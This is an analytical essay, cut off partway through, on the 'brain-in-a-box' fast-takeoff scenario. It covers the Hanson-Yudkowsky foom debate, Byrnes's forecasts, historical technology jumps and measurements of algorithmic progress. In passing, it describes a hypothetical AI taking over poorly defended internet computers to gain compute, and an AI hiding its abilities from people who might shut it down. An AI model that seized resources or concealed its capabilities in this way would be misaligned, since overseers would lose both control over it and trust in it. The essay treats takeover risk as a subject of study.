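# The brain-in-a-box scenario for sudden AI takeoff, and its critics

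## What the brain-in-a-box scenario claims

The brain-in-a-box scenario is a forecast of how artificial intelligence (AI) could overtake human beings. In this scenario, a small group of researchers with little computing power finds a new way for machines to learn. Their system looks unimpressive at first, but within weeks, months or at most a couple of years it can outthink people in essentially every field, while the world has hardly changed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a version of this from 2008, and the economist Robin Hanson argued against him. Steven Byrnes (2025) revived the idea in *Foom & Doom 1*, when most AI safety researchers thought it very unlikely or already refuted. Byrnes thinks that probably more than 95 percent of the people working on AI safety and governance instead expect today's AI systems to improve fairly smoothly until they reach superhuman ability.

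### The vocabulary of the dispute

Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to compute an output from its input. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it further. Here, the term also includes systems that companies build on such a network by adding tools, images and step-by-step reasoning.

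Training a network means running a learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to improve its output. Researchers call the computation this takes training compute and measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. OpenAI trained GPT-4, probably mostly during 2022, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure Byrnes cites from the research group Epoch. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same result with less training compute.

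In imitation learning, a system learns to produce what others produced in the same context, as an LLM does with human text. In reinforcement learning, the system makes its own attempts and a reward signal scores them. Developers now train LLMs by imitation first, then add reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a computer can check automatically, such as a program that passes its tests. Comparisons between LLMs and people often focus on sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill, and on continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience while a system is in use. An LLM's training ordinarily stops before its release.

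A paradigm is a broad family of AI methods that learn in the same way. LLMs are the current paradigm. Byrnes expects the next to be an algorithm that learns by the same principles as the human brain, and he calls such AI "brain-like AGI".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can work out how to do nearly any intellectual task a person can, without human guidance. By Byrnes's standard, an AGI could write a business plan, found the company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year without any human help. Superintelligence is AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

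Neither definition requires the system to know everything already. In Byrnes's illustration, a superintelligence might be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency because its training happened to include nothing on the subject. It would then spend a day reading and trying out the code, equivalent to months or years of human study, and would come to understand the subject more deeply than any expert.

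Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Yudkowsky and Hanson use "foom" for a fast takeoff that happens inside one project rather than across the economy. One possible cause is recursive self-improvement, a much older idea than the rest of the scenario, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next.

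### From Good's machine to foom

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

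Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the ordinary way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. If that guess is right, AI developers would pass human level quickly, as they do in the brain-in-a-box scenario.

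Good's expectations about the design are also close to Byrnes's. He imagined "vast artificial neural circuitry" that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child. But he expected the machine to be expensive, and put the price of simulating all the neurons of a brain at about a hundred billion dollars. His argument also gives no timescale for the explosion and no reason to expect it in any one place.

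Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the scenario in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from June 2011. On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky claimed that at some point in the development of AI there would probably be a fast, local increase in capability. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He said the resulting AI would be so far ahead of everything else that it could quickly deliver technology that would take people decades to develop.

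"Local" meant that one AI would do this by itself. Yudkowsky expected this because he thought AI systems with different designs would have great trouble sharing what they learn. If two of them saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it in what is effectively a private language. A developer would then find it easier to have a new system learn everything again than to import an old one's knowledge. So AI projects would trade little with each other, and a leading project's progress would not speed up the others.

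He attributed the speed chiefly to recursive self-improvement, which he compared to reinvesting the interest on a bond, but he named other causes too. He thought the step from chimpanzee to human hinted at a threshold in general intelligence, where a machine becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". A sudden increase in hardware could also cause a fast takeoff. An AI that was improving too slowly to matter might suddenly multiply its computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or renting a great many.

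Yudkowsky also did not think the hardware had to be large at the start. He suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996, could hold a mind roughly as formidable as a human one, because he thought the brain, as a product of evolution, was not especially well designed. He called this a very rough eyeball estimate with no real numbers behind it.

Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, and he did not rule out a great acceleration. He counted three earlier ones, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the growth of the world economy sped up a hundredfold or more. But he disputed that the next acceleration would be local. Humans did displace their rivals almost completely, but the first farmers split the gains about equally with neighbours who copied them or interbred with them, and Edinburgh's early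 start in the Industrial Revolution did not let it take over the world. Hanson thought the gains had become more widely shared mainly because knowledge leaked more and more easily between groups.

This rested on a different view of invention. Hanson wrote that most tools need not only a few key insights but also "thousands of small insights" that accumulate across a large community of builders and users. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who built tools in order to build better tools, and whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart's team seemed the small group most likely to improve itself into dominance, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

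Hanson expected AI to develop like other technologies. Once real products appeared, developers would settle on common standards, trade parts and improvements, and overtake anyone working alone from scratch. Partial advances at many firms would add up to a takeoff of the whole economy.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a mind's power comes mainly from its knowledge or its architecture. Hanson compared a mind to a city. New York is strong because of everything in it, and a planner who laid out better streets in the desert would attract few people. Likewise, he argued, an AI with a clever architecture but little knowledge would stay far behind unless it could inherit what people already know. Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered most, since chimpanzees have nearly the same brain parts as people but do no science. Asked in effect how many deep insights researchers still lacked,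 he said in 2011 that it was probably about ten: "Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either."

The phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" comes from that 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, not from the 2008 posts. Yudkowsky said someone else had coined it: "I love that phrase, so I stole it." He described an AI team, much like the hopeful ones of the day, that gains some deep new insights, combines them with the field's published work, and goes into its basement to build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. An audience member asked why such a team would not release partial results along the way, as most inventors do. Yudkowsky replied, to laughter, that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish. Hanson said the scenario had a small chance of coming true, but enough of one to justify some people working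 on it.

### Byrnes's version and its numbers

By 2025, large companies with very large data centres were building the leading AI systems, and many researchers had stopped taking seriously the idea that advanced AI could be built in a basement. Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety research, still takes it seriously. He thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm, and that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has and LLMs lack.

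To show how much he expects of it, Byrnes compares three views of what AI would need before it could do, say, industrial design. An economist might expect people to spend years adapting AI to the work. Someone who expects LLMs to become AGI thinks AIs will eventually do the adapting. Byrnes thinks no adapting will be needed. Humans are eight billion copies of basically one brain design, and those who want to do industrial design just figure it out, so he thinks copies of one AGI design could do the same.

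He guesses that human-level AI running at human speed will need something like one consumer gaming graphics card, and that such a card would also be enough to train it from scratch. He estimates that training it would take 1,000 times less compute than training the LLMs that companies were working on in 2022. GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a thousandth of that would be 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Training on a single card might take many months, so Byrnes expects developers to use something more like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. Ten of them are still inexpensive and nearly impossible for a government to track. He thinks training from random starting values to the level of an adult human will take maybe a couple of weeks with this hardware. All this follows from his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he states the estimate in the essay without defending it.

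Byrnes departs further from the common view in his estimate of how much research remains. He thinks it will take maybe 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the stage where the new paradigm is "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence.

Byrnes expects the new paradigm to need a lot of work before it does anything impressive, such as helping with AI research, opening up huge commercial opportunities, or even just being visibly intelligent. Until then, he says, it will resemble probabilistic programming today, a branch of computing with some enthusiasts, a few benchmark wins and a few niche uses that few people care about. He claims that very little work remains once the paradigm gets past that stage.

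Byrnes argues this from how the two kinds of system learn. An LLM acquires much human ability early, through imitation, and then approaches a ceiling where human knowledge runs out. A brain-like learner, by contrast, has to work its way up to human ability. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which began with random play and had no human games to copy. Bringing AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far superhuman took very little more. He also argues that any obstacle that could keep a brain-like learner from superintelligence would already have kept it from being useful. Once useful, such a learner could also be upgraded in ways no human brain can be, with more neurons, higher speed, and copies that merge what each has learned.

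Byrnes expects a short takeoff because it would require little work and only short training runs. He puts the calendar time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at zero to two years. It could be zero because a single training run might pass both marks, perhaps within the same week. Developers could choose to go slowly, but he thinks that would realistically add months, and only if one group was far ahead and kept the algorithm secret. He expects superintelligence to appear before anyone has put the new paradigm to general use, in a world much like the present one except for better chips and cheaper LLMs.

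How long the takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it begins, so a person can believe both that superintelligence is decades away and that the takeoff will be over in a few months. Byrnes tends to say it will begin in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050 counting from June 2025, but he adds that nobody knows. He desperately hopes that the people looking for the algorithm will keep failing, at least until there is a much better plan for making such an AI safe.

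Byrnes takes the small team, the modest hardware and the single project from Yudkowsky. His main departure is that takeoff needs no recursive self-improvement. As Byrnes reads him, Yudkowsky has usually put great weight on AI becoming excellent at AI research and then rebuilding itself. Byrnes replies that an AI will become that good at AI research through a competence that carries over to every other field, so the critical part of takeoff will be over by the time it can rebuild itself. Self-improvement could still happen, but it would only slightly shorten an already short period.

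This also separates Byrnes from *AI 2027*, which forecasts a takeoff nearly as sharp. *AI 2027* argues that AI is hard to improve and getting harder, but that a fast-growing research effort, largely by AIs, will more than make up for this. Byrnes thinks that with the right paradigm, AI will be easy to improve, so an ordinary research effort will be enough.

Byrnes and Yudkowsky also differ about the brain. In 2011 Yudkowsky called it "a completely crap design" and said that nobody should want to build a machine that worked like it. Byrnes takes the brain as the model. Once researchers understand in broad outline how it figures things out, he expects some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers to supply the details wherever they get stuck.

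### The claims the scenario depends on

The scenario needs four things to be true.

1. **A much better learning algorithm exists, and nobody has discovered it.** Byrnes's chief evidence is the human brain. If there is no such algorithm, or if intelligence is the mass of accumulated detail that Hanson described, there is nothing for a small team to find.

2. **The algorithm needs little computing power.** This is the part that puts the box in a basement. An algorithm that needed a giant data centre could still bring a fast takeoff, but it would happen inside one of a few rich companies or governments, where others could at least see the building.

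3. **Little work separates its first impressive version from superintelligence.** The suddenness comes from here. Byrnes infers it mainly from the simplicity of the undiscovered core, so evidence against a simple core also counts against a short last stretch. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a long-standing opponent of Yudkowsky on this point, expects weaker versions to be useful first and to change the world by degrees.

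4. **LLMs do not get there first.** If they do, a new paradigm arrives in a world that superintelligence has already transformed, and LLMs may well be what discovers it. Byrnes believes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever further training or tools developers give them. He says openly that he does not argue for this in the essay, and that he could be wrong.

Recursive self-improvement could speed up the takeoff, but in Byrnes's version the takeoff is already fast without it. It matters more if the third claim is false. If a lot of work remains after the first impressive version, AIs doing that work themselves might still finish it quickly, and the takeoff would then look more like the one Yudkowsky described in 2008.

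## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

The brain-in-a-box scenario involves an enormous jump in technology. The rarer large jumps have been, the more special evidence the scenario needs. The number of past jumps depends heavily on what one measures.

### Two measures of suddenness

By Christiano's test, a takeoff is gradual if world output, the total value of what the world's economies produce, doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise it is sudden. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of roughly 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. So a gradual takeoff would still be very fast, but people would live through several years of obvious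 upheaval before the fastest growth. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff by this test, since in *Foom & Doom 1* he forecasts no such upheaval before superintelligence.

Yudkowsky objects that economic output is a poor measure of AI progress. Regulators can hold a product back for years, and he has seriously suggested that AI could wipe everyone out before self-driving cars are on general sale. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would add little to output, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. An AI that expected people to switch it off might also hide its abilities. Output could then grow at its usual pace until the catastrophe.

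Alexander illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose an AI's IQ triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The underlying rate was the same in both years. (Yudkowsky thinks the underlying progress will jump as well.)

This objection seems right to me as far as it goes. It also means that if output shows no four-year doubling, AI may have leapt ahead, or people may just have been slow to use it.

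<br>

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the small research group AI Impacts kept expanding until 2020, measures jumps in the technology itself by how many years of progress at the old rate they are worth. If a quantity that normally doubles every 10 years suddenly rises 32-fold, the jump equals five doublings, or 50 years of progress. If the previous record was already five years old, AI Impacts would subtract those five years and count 45.

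If a quantity already doubles every year, the same 32-fold rise would put it only five years ahead of trend. A thousandfold rise would put it about ten years ahead, and a jump of a century would require a rise by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A major advance in a fast-moving field could therefore look modest when measured in years, which may be one reason AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

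### The historical record

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings and the strength of explosives. It called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it. Fifteen trends had at least one large jump, and twelve (32 percent) had one that was also robust. Ten events produced all of these large, robust jumps.

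| Event | What jumped | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 years |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 years |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
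| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

Several of these jumps mattered little. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

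Other jumps happened when a technology that had been improving elsewhere crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes grew faster for 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' 1903 plane had had that range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. She thinks an observer who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump. A new AI paradigm might likewise improve in obscurity and then suddenly pass LLMs, though anyone who knew which measure to watch would have some warning.

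Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, come closest to the scenario. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material. This was a modest jump, equal to 26 years of progress at the earlier rate. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record stood at about 125. In about two years, the new family of materials went from slightly ahead of the old one to far ahead. But the later gains came from a rapid series of discoveries, and the higher temperatures did not themselves drive further gains or carry over to other fields.

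Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, the strength of explosives per unit of weight rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, which helps to explain the suddenness, but the Manhattan Project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The LessWrong post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that physics alone cannot explain the bomb's sudden arrival, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was part of the technical progress. A commenter rejected this as fitting history to a pattern. Either way, the bomb is a precedent for a sudden leap in power, but its cost makes it a poor precedent for a cheap one.

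### What rate to take from it

AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year. At that rate, a given trend has about a 2.5 percent chance of such a jump over 25 years, the far end of Byrnes's range for when takeoff begins. The average includes long stretches of early history when little changed. Six of the ten events came between 1918 and 1987, so a rate for modern times would be higher.

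The way AI Impacts chose its trends, however, raises the figure. It searched for cases that people already suspected of being sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and offered a bounty for suggestions. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Other choices could hide jumps. It followed some trends only for short periods, and it left out cases with unclear earlier data. The printing press is missing from the list of ten because of its unclear data, although the price of books fell steeply after its invention.

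AI Impacts also excludes the moment when a new kind of thing first works, which must happen once for every measure that starts at zero. Yudkowsky's favourite examples are often of this kind. He argues that the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly, rather than a bigger version of one that had failed. Much of his disagreement with Christiano is about whether AGI would count as a new kind of thing or as more of an existing one, so the historical rate of jumps cannot settle it.

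The frequency of jumps also depends on what is measured. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and eleven of those had a large jump. Six tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton one person could gin in a day, and AI Impacts counted no large jumps among them. Six trends are too few to prove much, but the difference suggests that jumps are rarer in the qualities people most want to improve. Christiano expects AI to become useful gradually for a similar reason.

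AI Impacts' data give some support to Hanson's argument that invention consists mostly of many small advances. His own evidence was the history of whole economies, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with no single moment of industrialisation. In the trends AI Impacts studied, large and robust jumps supplied on average 14 percent of all progress. The rest came from smaller steps or from jumps too uncertain to count. Even in the trends that had a large, robust jump, such jumps supplied only 38 percent. These figures measure progress in height, speed and so on rather than economic value, so they test his claim only indirectly. They also describe what usually happens, and the brain-in-a-box scenario requires only one exception.

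To support their views, Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and the step from chimpanzees to humans, and Christiano cites chess programs, computers and ships. Whether ships jumped ahead of trend depends on the curve one fits. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead of an exponential trend eleven times, but never that far ahead of a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. Judging from the record, a large jump in any particular technology seems unlikely, with a chance of perhaps a few percent over a generation. That estimate is so rough that good evidence about AI itself could easily outweigh it.

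### Byrnes's exceptions

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes mostly accepts this, conceding that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that bring massive new capabilities and could have come many years earlier. He offers four exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 (whose thickest part is nearer the hands) and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

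The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, even when there is money in it. Neither brought a massive new capability. The chain reaction did, but turning it into a weapon took one of the largest industrial projects of its time. Bitcoin fits the scenario best because it was a simple design that worked almost at once. Yudkowsky points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. But far fewer people were trying to invent digital money before Bitcoin than are now trying to improve AI. These examples make it believable that researchers have overlooked a simple AI algorithm, but they don't show that this is likely.

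### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Byrnes also answered the objection that someone would already have found a much better paradigm if one existed. He replied that some things are just hard to find, and compared the undiscovered algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers dates from 1859 and was still unproved in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. Things that are hard to find need not be intricate, he added, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight. He also gave the example of causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere correlations. Researchers were confused about it for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

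*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, an AI system made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that it was correct.

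Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version of the proof would be about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge first said it would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. He added that he would bet most of the proof was unnecessary.

The Riemann proof seems less novel than many people expected. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Zador's provisional judgement, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, is that existing kinds of mathematics were enough. Alpöge describes some new ideas, which he and Claude first tried in a simplified setting, but he says the argument derives from an older proof of a related result and uses an astounding amount of existing mathematics.

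Mathematicians began shortening the proof almost immediately. On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that builds on one colleague's simplification and another's exposition. It is not yet a complete proof because it relies on a bound she does not derive. A separate attempt by a human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, runs to 940 pages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Masullo himself considers it far from ready.

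So far the example does not support Byrnes, because the only complete proof is immensely intricate. But the length of a first proof is weak evidence of the length of the shortest one, and if someone finds a short proof of Holtz's missing bound, the hypothesis will become a good example of something simple that took a very long time to find. Even then, it would give the brain-in-a-box scenario only limited support, because the simple proof would have come after the complicated one, with the help of an AI that a large company had trained. The scenario requires a small team with little computing power to find the simple version first.

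The episode better supports another of Byrnes's points, that informed people can badly misjudge how far off a breakthrough is. Five weeks before the proof, Tao said that the problem was beyond current AI and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035. But this breakthrough came from an LLM, the kind of AI that Byrnes expects to fall short.

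### How the 2008 forecasts fared

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw the kind of AI that companies later built. Hanson thought AI systems learned slowly because they knew too little, so he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common knowledge into a computer by hand. LLMs instead picked up their knowledge from text through a general learning method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture. Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be software copies of human brains, and Alexander notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than the technology for making such copies.

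Hanson was more accurate about the importance of inherited knowledge and resources. Much of LLMs' ability comes from what people have already written, and companies trained them in huge data centres. Nobody has come close to running a human-level mind on a desktop computer from 2008, which Yudkowsky suspected was possible.

Each man was partly right about whether AI systems can share what they learn. Researchers can join a network trained on text to one trained on images, and can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their weights, so differences in how networks represent information are less of a barrier than Yudkowsky supposed. But averaging works best when the networks share a starting point, and developers still do a lot of training from scratch.

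Yudkowsky acknowledged one large error in an online discussion in September 2021, writing that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than the part of a forecast one feels sure of. That is a fair lesson about speed, but the gains came over a decade, from several organisations working largely in public, and did not depend on an AI rebuilding itself. In those respects, the period looked more like Hanson's forecast than Yudkowsky's. Their main disagreement, over whether one project will eventually leave all the others behind within weeks, is still open.

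## Whether algorithms or scale have driven AI progress

A small team could overtake companies with giant data centres only if a better algorithm made up for an enormous shortage of computing power. The history of language models shows how much algorithmic improvements have helped so far. This evidence is indirect because Byrnes expects a different paradigm, but it covers more than a decade of intense work on learning methods.

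The usual account is that compute and algorithms have both improved very fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5× a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly 2× to 6× a year. Even if efficiency improved 3× a year, a result that takes a giant data centre today would take a thousandth of the compute in a little over six years. But researchers disagree about how large the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is, where it comes from, and whether developers with little compute benefit from it.

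### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

An algorithm's quality has no natural unit, so researchers express it in compute. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 10¹⁹, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10×. Researchers can estimate such gains from the published results of many models or by training models with and without an improvement.

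Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for more than 400 language models tested on three standard bodies of text. They could use about 231 of these models, from 2012 to 2023, for which they knew how well the model predicted the next piece of text, how many adjustable numbers (parameters) it had, and how much text it had trained on.

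Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error falls as models grow. In its simplest form, the error is A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To account for algorithmic progress, they assumed that the value of each parameter and each word of text grows exponentially over time, then found the two growth rates that best fitted the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates combine into one for compute.

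They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8× a year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64× to about 1.5× a year. An earlier version of the paper gave a narrower range of 5 to 14 months.

Much of the later dispute concerns the claim that better algorithms did as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023. The figure comes from applying a halving time of 7.5 months to those nine years, which gives 14.4 halvings, and 2 to the power of 14.4 is about 22,000. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and warned that they had not observed a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they estimated that this growth accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance.

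Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, described another weakness in its method in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The method assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

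### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring how much individual improvements contributed. They ran ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all LLMs, in 2017. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory. A transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, with each word drawing directly on the words before it.

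Most of the improvements were worth less than 2× each. All of them together, including the move from LSTM to transformer, gave 7.9× at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they had not tested:

- 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word
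- about 3× for better data
- about 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into pieces

The product is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76. That leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

Their explanation is scale-dependent improvement, a change of method whose benefit grows with training compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest score and 1/29 to reach a better one. They extrapolated this growing advantage to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352× gain.

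The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the rule in 2020, and it put too much into the model. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because his experiments were small. The two rules give similar results at the scale he tested but diverge as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 levels of compute, the correction was worth 3.7×.

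All the improvements that do not depend on scale came to 2.6× in this reconstruction, which brings the total to 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, or about 3,360× using the unrounded factors. Because gains multiply, researchers compare their shares on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of the total. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Better data, many small improvements, or an error in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

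Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an example of how such gains can mislead. Suppose transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. If N is 20, a developer that switches to transformers in 2018 gets a model that matches an LSTM trained with 20 times the compute. If the developer then changes only the amount of compute it uses, its 2025 model matches an LSTM trained with 200 times the compute. A comparison with LSTMs would show a further tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, about 39 percent a year, even though the algorithm stayed the same.

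The choice of baseline can even determine whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant 2× advantage.

Small developers gained much less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20× gain, less than the 32× gain expected from faster hardware over ten years under Moore's law.

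### How far to trust the reconstruction

The extrapolation is very long. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, reports that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 concern models with over 100,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two scaling curves by 25 percent either way and found that the transformer and Chinchilla still accounted for a majority of the total gain. This supports their result if the curves stay straight, but doesn't show that they do. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and put much less effort into LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap, as they did for one old training procedure that people had long thought unsuitable for transformers.

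Ho's original data aren't enough to settle the question, because compute and publication date rose together, making their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues tested formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose. Anson Ho now gives the scale-dependent explanation considerable weight, but he doubts that it accounts for everything. He notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data would explain that more easily.

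*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past improvements favoured large scale but offers another reason for it. Developers had more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well. Had their compute been fixed, they might have found methods that got more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. On this view, the dependence on scale reflects what developers were looking for and may not be a general property of learning algorithms. This matters for whether an AI could improve itself on fixed hardware.

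*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a separate comparison of models, also finds that compute drove most of the progress at the frontier. The top models' training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry was equivalent to increasing compute about 7.5-fold. Technique mattered more among small models, some of which scored slightly higher than their predecessors with less compute, thanks to shared progress and methods private to each company.

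### Byrnes's breakdown and the nanochat check

Byrnes sorts LLM progress into five kinds. He warns that he wrote the analysis quickly and has no experience of training LLMs.

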